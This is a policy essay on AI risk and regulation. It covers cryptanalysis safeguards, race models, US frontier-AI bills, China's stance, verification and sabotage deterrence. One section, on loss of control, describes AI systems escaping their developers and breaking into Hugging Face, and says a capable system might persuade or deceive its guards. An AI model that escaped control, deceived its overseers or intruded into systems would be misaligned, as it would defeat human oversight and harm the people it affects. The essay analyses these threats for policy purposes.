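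Britain responded more calmly. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and said the agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. But Whitehouse complained that some people treated the dates as optional.

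The British deadline is more than three years later than the one Anthropic and OpenAI set for themselves. The companies know what they found and have engineers available, so they can move faster than most organisations. If Whitehouse is right that only states can use the discovery for now, a small business can probably wait longer than a defence ministry. But a timetable designed for the threat from quantum computers may be too slow for a weakness that another AI model could find.

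Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the protection without doing anything. If half of the remaining traffic switches each year, about 21% of all traffic would still use the old encryption in June 2027, and about 2% at the end of 2030. Serious gaps could remain even when these shares are small, because the link that controls a power station carries very little traffic. Digital signatures need a separate upgrade.

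The new standards could have weaknesses too. On November 30, Anthropic published separate research on a theoretical quantum attack against them. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the NCSC judged that the research did not threaten the standards and that organisations should keep to their existing timetables. However, the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than usual, and treats the ability to change algorithms easily as part of the migration. An organisation that builds this ability now will need less time to change algorithms when the next weakness appears.

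### Anthropic's block on codebreaking research

On December 8, Anthropic banned customers from using Claude to invent or improve attacks on cryptography in common use, or on the hard mathematics that keeps it secure. Martin writes that the ban followed reports that the NSA was pressing AI companies to curb such research. The ban covers attacks on both current algorithms and their post-quantum replacements. It applies to every customer, including the security professionals in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

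Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* says customers should still be able to add encryption to an app, find bugs in cryptographic code and replace outdated algorithms. The company expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on Claude Opus. Those sessions probably belong mostly to specialists. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards may stop people from designing new cryptography or doing research in number theory and computational complexity.

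Unlike Project Glasswing, which gave outside defenders a dangerous capability, this block withholds one from them. Withholding it is easier to justify for cryptography than for software flaws, because most defenders only have to install the new standards. But cryptographers trust an algorithm after many people have tried and failed to break it, as Anthropic and OpenAI explain in their joint statement. Outside researchers can no longer use Claude to try to break the new standards. If those standards contain a serious weakness, a foreign team with its own model might find it first.

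### When the buffer is too short

Toner concedes that her strategy could fail. If AI advances very quickly, society might face several new threats within a few years, along with economic disruption, international turmoil and the possible loss of control over AI systems. In that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even a single threat could cause enormous damage if the buffer were very short or the defences very hard to put in place.

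Security teams respond more slowly to each threat when they face several at once. Suppose a team working on one problem can fix half of its remaining exposed systems every six months. After six months, 50% are still exposed. If the team splits its time equally between two such problems, fixing half of the systems takes 12 months for each problem, and 71% are still exposed to each after six months. In late 2026, many security teams had to deal with many newly found software flaws and an urgent change of cryptography at the same time.

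The buffer may also be zero (t = 0 in the timing model) if, as Toner fears, a new technique suddenly improves models that people have already downloaded. Every system that lacked protection beforehand would then be exposed. Restricting the next model would not help, because attackers could apply the technique to the old one. Forecasts might also miss the danger, since tests of the original model would not show what it could do with better software around it.

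Defences that do not depend on a particular forecast are the best preparation for an attack that nobody forecast. A hospital can make offline backups and divide up its network without knowing how the next attack will work. When a threat is forecast, the hospital can use the months before it arrives to make the repairs specific to that threat.

### AI systems that escape human control

Toner does not extend her argument to AI systems that act against people's wishes and escape human control, where she is much less confident that adaptation would work. Societies have long experience adapting to dangerous tools in the hands of criminals and hostile states, but none dealing with machines more capable than people.

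Restriction buys time for hardening only if a new capability takes a while to reach attackers. There may be no such delay when the threat is an AI system escaping control, because it could do so while still inside the company that built it, on the day it first becomes able to. Differential access, in which a developer gives its strongest model to defenders, is also less reliable in this case because the developer has to trust the model that is the threat.

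Hardening could still help a little. For example, better security might have stopped the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. But a more capable system could look for weaknesses people have not thought of, and might persuade or deceive the staff who guard it.

Limits on frontier development therefore make more sense against loss of control than against misuse. In a loss of control, the dangerous system would be among the most capable in existence, a frontier target in Toner's terms, so a government would need to watch only a few companies.

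Toner suspects that this explains part of the dispute over nonproliferation. When she questions people who argue for it, many say they worry about an AI takeover at least as much as about terrorists. They also expect such fast progress that restrictions need to last only a short time. They would delay open releases by a year or two and stop China from stealing American models, to give defenders time to prepare. She finds this close to her own view, and thinks they may talk about terrorists because a takeover sounds less respectable. As a result, she thinks, they seem to be defending a permanent system of control that many of them do not want.

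## Whether rivals' AI development is a reason not to regulate at home

A limit on frontier development binds companies in the country that imposes it, while developers elsewhere can carry on. In the United States, this is one of the main arguments against regulating AI, and its supporters nearly always have China in mind as the rival.

### The competition argument

A rule slows the companies that obey it and raises their costs, while rivals abroad keep working at full speed. A year or two later, the country that made the rule faces the same hackers and the same risk of engineered pathogens, because attackers can still get the same AI capabilities elsewhere. But its defenders have weaker AI than they would have had without the rule, and possibly weaker than a hostile state's.

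People can accept this argument without thinking AI is safe, because the more dangerous advanced AI is, the more it matters who gets it first. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they told the US government before the public. If a Chinese company had found them first, American officials might have learned of them only after an attack.

A lead can also give a country time to work on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted the United States to compete fiercely for this reason. A country a year ahead can spend six months making its systems safe and still finish first, but a country level with its rival cannot. Aschenbrenner hoped that Washington would then use its strong position to set up an international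 safety regime.

In AISI's tests of hacking ability, the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, so a rule that delayed American developers by a year would more than erase that lead. President Trump has summed up the stakes as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, worries about overregulation have also led the federal government to oppose states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

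The claim about defence is the weakest part of the argument. Most hospitals and water companies need staff and money more than a better model, and defenders can also use foreign open-weight models. The argument is much stronger for work that only a frontier model can do, such as finding a new kind of weakness before an enemy does.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

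A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, the losers each get 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", is how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, teams don't care which of them wins safely. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, a view expressed in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each team gives up safety until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the greater chance of disaster. This happens at

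s = μ / (n × e)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Now suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader can then afford a safety level of

s = Δ / e

again up to a maximum of 1. If it chose more safety than that, the second team would prefer to cut corners and overtake it.

The table gives the average risk of disaster when μ is 1. At that value, the most skilled team's advantage over the least skilled equals the advantage a team gains by abandoning safety altogether.

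| Teams | Enmity (e) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the risk because the leader usually has a smaller lead. Greater enmity raises it because teams will accept more danger to avoid losing. Knowledge can also raise it, because teams that know they are close have a strong reason to cut corners, while teams that know nothing choose a level of safety suited to an average race. If skill counts for twice as much (μ = 2), the risk for two hostile, fully informed teams falls from 67% to 42%, because a weaker team gains less by cutting corners.

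The same equations can show what happens if one country regulates. Suppose e is 1, everyone knows all capabilities, and the leading country is 0.3 ahead of its only rival. Without a rule, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If a law forces the leader to choose full safety, the rival can win with any safety level below 0.7. It has no reason to take more risk than that, so the rival wins and the risk falls to about 30%.

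Adding a third team 0.1 behind the rival reverses the result. The rival now has to stay ahead of the third team, so its safety level can be no higher than 0.1. The risk is 90% with the rule and 70% without it. One country's rule can therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the other competitors are to each other. In both cases, the country that made the rule loses the race.

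These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first team to finish wins everything, that safety work always slows a team down, and that each team makes a single choice that nobody can enforce or change. In reality, some safety work makes a product more useful, and rivals can share research on how to control AI. Rendall and colleagues think sharing this research might succeed even if other agreements fail, because whichever team finished first would then know more about controlling the AI it built.

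The model also covers accidents caused by the winner's AI. But winning the race does not remove the threat of AI-assisted hacking or biological weapons, because an attacker can also use the systems that finish second and third.

### What different rules cost in a race

Some rules slow developers far more than others, but the competition argument does not distinguish between them. Suppose a country's best models are five months ahead of its rival's, and the rival makes progress independently.

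| Rule at home | What happens to the five-month lead | Effect on a rival that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| A halt to frontier training | It shrinks by a month for every month of the halt | The rival catches up after five months and may then take the lead |
| A 30-day wait before each release | It falls to about four months and stays there | The rival gets access to each model's answers a month later |
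| A security standard for model weights | It shrinks slightly if security work slows research | Theft becomes harder |
| A duty to report serious incidents | Almost nothing | None, unless reports leak |

The 30-day wait shortens the lead less than it seems to, because developers can train the next model while officials review the last one, so the delays do not add up. By contrast, a rule that permanently slowed research by 10% would shorten the lead by about 1.2 months every year and eliminate the five-month lead in a little over four years. Defenders can still use a model during a release delay if the developer gives them early access, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing.

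Assuming that a rival progresses independently exaggerates the drawbacks of regulating at home. If the rival catches up partly by training on the outputs of American models, a delay in the United States slows the rival too. A long halt would eventually leave it with no newer American model to copy.

Unlike other AI rules, security rules can help the country that adopts them keep its lead. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the benefit of months of work at once, so spending a few weeks on preventing the theft may be worthwhile even for a government that cares only about winning. The strictest protections against state hackers are an exception, because they could slow research considerably.

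Congress has considered rules of several of these kinds. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The competition argument applies fully to that bill. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from George Whitesides's office, describes a much lighter measure that would have the government monitor how well frontier systems can do AI research by themselves. Adam Schiff's office announced a third bill in July, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). It would help companies share information about distillation and other attacks, which would hinder foreign competitors while placing little burden on American developers.

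Even reporting rules can help rivals if they expose secrets. Patrick Hedger of the technology industry group NetChoice warns in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that audits and data sharing could put trade secrets at risk. His concern is reasonable, because a regulator that holds details of every frontier model is an attractive target for foreign spies. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting what developers must hand over and requiring the regulator to protect it.

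### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

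| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main demand on developers | Likely cost in a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | Independent organisations | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Low, unless the government blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before each release | Depends on how long approval takes |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, and limits on the growth of capabilities if the regulator sets them | Possibly high |

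The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, which Jay Obernolte's office presented in July as a national framework based on risk (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, that version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Representative Lori Trahan's revision turned the federal rules into a minimum that states may exceed. It also added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally signed on to the new version.

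Competition from rivals is a weak reason to oppose most of what the FRONTIER Act requires. An earlier draft set the penalty at $1 million per violation, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. A company training such a model could afford both the audits and an occasional fine, so the more serious concern is that the penalties might not change its behaviour.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the Act's effect on American companies should be compared with that of the present informal system. A statute with fixed deadlines might delay companies less than negotiations in which nobody knows what officials want, but a slow licensing office could delay them more.

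The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Government evaluators would test models before release and also before companies used them internally, which matters most for loss of control.

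The draft would also let CAISI require developers to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use its powers to ban fully automated AI research. Of everything in the three proposals, this power is the most open to the competition argument, because a rival that automated its own research might move ahead very quickly. But the power is discretionary, so CAISI could set loose limits while a rival was close behind and tighten them if the rival agreed to similar ones.

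Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability might encourage better security, but it would be harder to enforce against a foreign company that publishes weights and has no American offices. An American company could therefore pay for risks that its foreign competitor ignores.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months, although the emergency power would apply almost immediately. Eighteen months is more than twice the longest lag of open-weight models behind closed ones that AISI measured for hacking in 2026, so open-weight models will probably match today's closed models well before the main rules begin. The Act would therefore have to deal mainly with dangers from later models.

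The White House's "SI Force" told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. The administration also wants to stay ahead of China, so it evidently thinks outside audits are compatible with that aim.

### What China does

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest that it is racing. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that people linked to the United States have created and promoted almost the whole story of a race. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they benefit when officials fear that regulation will help China.

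Public conduct is limited evidence, since a government could hide its most ambitious programme. But mistaken fear can also do harm, because if American officials act as though they are in a race, Chinese officials may decide that they must join it. In the race model, talk of a race raises e.

China also regulates AI at home. Public-facing AI services must undergo government security reviews and register before launch, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). By the end of 2025, developers had registered more than 700 models. Chinese companies narrowed the gap with American ones under such a requirement, which is evidence against the view that any approval requirement means losing the race.

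Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, even after Washington allowed some sales. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably take every good chip it could get. But Beijing may be doing this to build a domestic chip industry that American export controls cannot harm, which would make China a stronger competitor later.

Chinese officials have also expressed concern about dangerous AI capabilities. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, cited Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He warned that such models make attacks on China's critical infrastructure cheaper and easier, though he did not accuse anyone of using these two against China. The next day, China's internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which lists loss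 of control as a core risk. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

Sceptics reply that much of China's regulation is censorship. The first of Chen's six risks was the threat to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security". A review that checks whether a chatbot repeats political rumours does not stop it from writing an exploit. The registration rules did not prevent Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. The new framework is also guidance rather than law.

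This reply is largely right about the present rules. They show that China can impose controls on its AI companies while those companies stay competitive, but not that Beijing would accept a limit on frontier capabilities. Open-weight releases also serve a national purpose. Chen described AI as an "international public good" and criticised closed systems, and Martin reports that analysts see the releases partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence technical standards.

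Sceptics also expect Beijing to cheat on any agreement. China routinely denies hacking operations that Western researchers attribute to it. Earlier in 2026, leaked documents appeared to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. This evidence is a good reason not to rely on a promise alone, but a weaker reason to reject an agreement that inspectors can check, or a domestic rule that would be worthwhile whatever China did.

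### The biological weapons precedent

The United States has given up a dangerous technology before while its main rival, the Soviet Union, carried on. In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the country ended its offensive programme, destroyed its stockpile and kept only defensive research. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The treaty came into force in 1975 with no inspection system.

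The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made medicines and vaccines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

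Supporters of the competition argument can point out that neither American restraint nor a treaty it had signed led the Soviet Union to stop. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had hidden their programme better. Honest restraint may therefore fail to reassure a rival that cannot check it.

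Supporters of restraint can answer that giving up biological weapons did not cause the United States to lose the Cold War or suffer a Soviet biological attack. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its scientists could still work on vaccines and detection. The treaty also helped establish a norm against biological weapons, which gave other countries grounds to object when a state later built them. The Soviet programme harmed Soviet citizens at Sverdlovsk, so continuing it was not a clear advantage.

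The United States gave up little when it renounced biological weapons, because they were hard to control in war and it had other ways to deter an enemy. It would lose far more by giving up frontier AI models, which can find flaws in a bank's software, help to design medicines and earn their developers billions of dollars. The precedent fits a narrower rule better, such as a ban on training models specifically to design pathogens, because a country does not need to match its rival's offensive ability to defend itself.

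### Agreements that rivals can check

Both the race model and the Soviet case suggest that countries would restrain themselves more readily if they could see others doing the same. Barnett thinks almost any lasting restraint requires such verification, since a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. His precedent is START, the nuclear arms treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of each other's nuclear sites. The two countries trusted each other no more than they had over biological weapons, but the monitoring let each check whether the other was complying.

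Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to check, because they need big data centres full of specialised chips. Countries could declare their data centres, admit inspectors and use monitoring equipment to confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model. Satellite images and records of electricity use could help reveal undeclared sites. If one government did not trust the monitoring equipment, the other could switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm that they were off, though it would lose the income from running existing models.

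Research is much harder to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the techniques behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher regards experiments of that size as effectively undetectable. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in larger models, so anyone trying to advance the frontier eventually needs enough chips to attract attention.

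Scher lists 28 ways to help enforce limits on AI research. Some, such as rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with scientists and international search warrants, target secret projects. Others, such as resident auditors, apply to known AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept similar inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, which is few enough for governments to notice if many of the best disappear into a secret programme.

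That advantage would not last if AI systems took over the research, because a government can copy a model more easily than it can recruit scientists. Scher also informally estimates that making frontier research illegal would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Much of what remained could be the work that matters most, since a government running a secret programme would be the least likely to obey.

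The main objection to a verified agreement is that it may require more openness than either government will accept. Both countries probably have AI chips at secret military sites. A right to inspect can also go unused. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, but none ever has.

An agreement might also come too late for a particular model. Barnett points out that a country could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove it. The weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, and training normally produces many copies on different machines. Governments can therefore verify that nobody is training a model more easily than they can verify that nobody has kept one.

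Britain has proposed a less demanding agreement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The two most important countries, the United States and China, both belong to the G20 and so would be part of the talks.

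Broad principles are easier to accept than inspections of military sites, and they might lead to stricter rules later. The main objection is that countries could endorse them without changing anything. A promise of human oversight does not specify which experiments a developer should stop, and a government can leave its worst incident out of a voluntary disclosure. The proposed independent checks would help most if the checkers could choose what to examine and publish what they found.

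### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rely less on trust and more on the threat of sabotage against any rival that seeks dominance through AI. A state could begin with spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, and physically attack data centres as a last resort. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

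A state can threaten sabotage without a treaty, even if its rival would cheat on one. The threat could also weaken the competition argument. If China expected the United States to disable any Chinese project that came close to superintelligence, an American limit on such projects would give China less of an advantage.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that threats to attack a rival's AI projects would be believable or effective. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and bombing a data centre would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either power going to war over an activity that looks harmless from outside. The threat would be more believable if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, but by then an attack might be too late, and both governments would be under pressure to act quickly in a crisis. Each side may also misjudge the other's progress,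 because AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles.

Even if sabotage stopped one enormous project, it would not stop a medium-sized developer from publishing a model that helps criminals hack computers or make biological weapons.

Fear of sabotage or war also gives the leading country a reason to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The United States could keep developing AI, since the restraint concerns how AI is used. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance is in America's interest if it lowers the risk that an adversary attacks first.

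They give two reasons why adversaries might not believe such a promise. AI could make the United States so powerful that it would gain enormously from breaking its word and face little punishment. American intentions could also change, since a later president might not share the views of the one who made the promise. A public commitment might not help much, because American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary.

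Patell and Guest are more hopeful if adversaries are unsure whether AI can give one country decisive power. The United States would then only have to make the danger seem too small to justify a war, rather than prove that it would never abuse such power. In the race model, this would lower e, because a rival that expects to survive losing has less reason to cut corners.

### The closing window

People who oppose regulating AI at home because rivals are developing it usually assume that their government can regulate later, once the danger is clearer or a rival agrees to join in. Barnett argues that governments that wait may lose the ability to restrain AI at all, as chips spread to more owners, new methods let developers train models across several small sites, and societies come to depend on AI and the companies that provide it. He also thinks it is almost impossible to undo the damage once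 someone has released a catastrophically dangerous model.

Better training methods are perhaps the hardest of these changes to reverse. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and inspectors can reliably find any group of more than ten. The model would need only ten chips after about eight and a half years at the slowest rate, or a little over two years at the fastest.

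Governments may not notice when it becomes too late to stop AI development. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it is trained. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early, even though they may never need to stop development. They would track existing chips, build location checks into new ones, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and require developers to report capabilities and incidents. They would also exchange information with rivals, such as the locations of large data centres.

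The competition argument is weak against most of these steps, because they do not stop anyone from training a frontier model. Export controls on chip-making machines would even hinder rivals. But some steps have drawbacks. Barnett suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power in large data centres. This would make chips easier to track, but universities and small companies would depend more on a few cloud providers, some of which compete with them.

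The main objection to Barnett's argument is that preparation may only postpone the problem. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, which a register of large data centres could not prevent. Barnett would also restrict research into better methods, but inspectors cannot find experiments run on eight chips. A government could also use uncertainty about where the point of no return lies to justify a stricter measure every year, with no obvious limit. That is less of a problem for a register of chips, which governments could abandon if the danger did not appear, than for a ban on research, because nobody could measure the discoveries lost to it.
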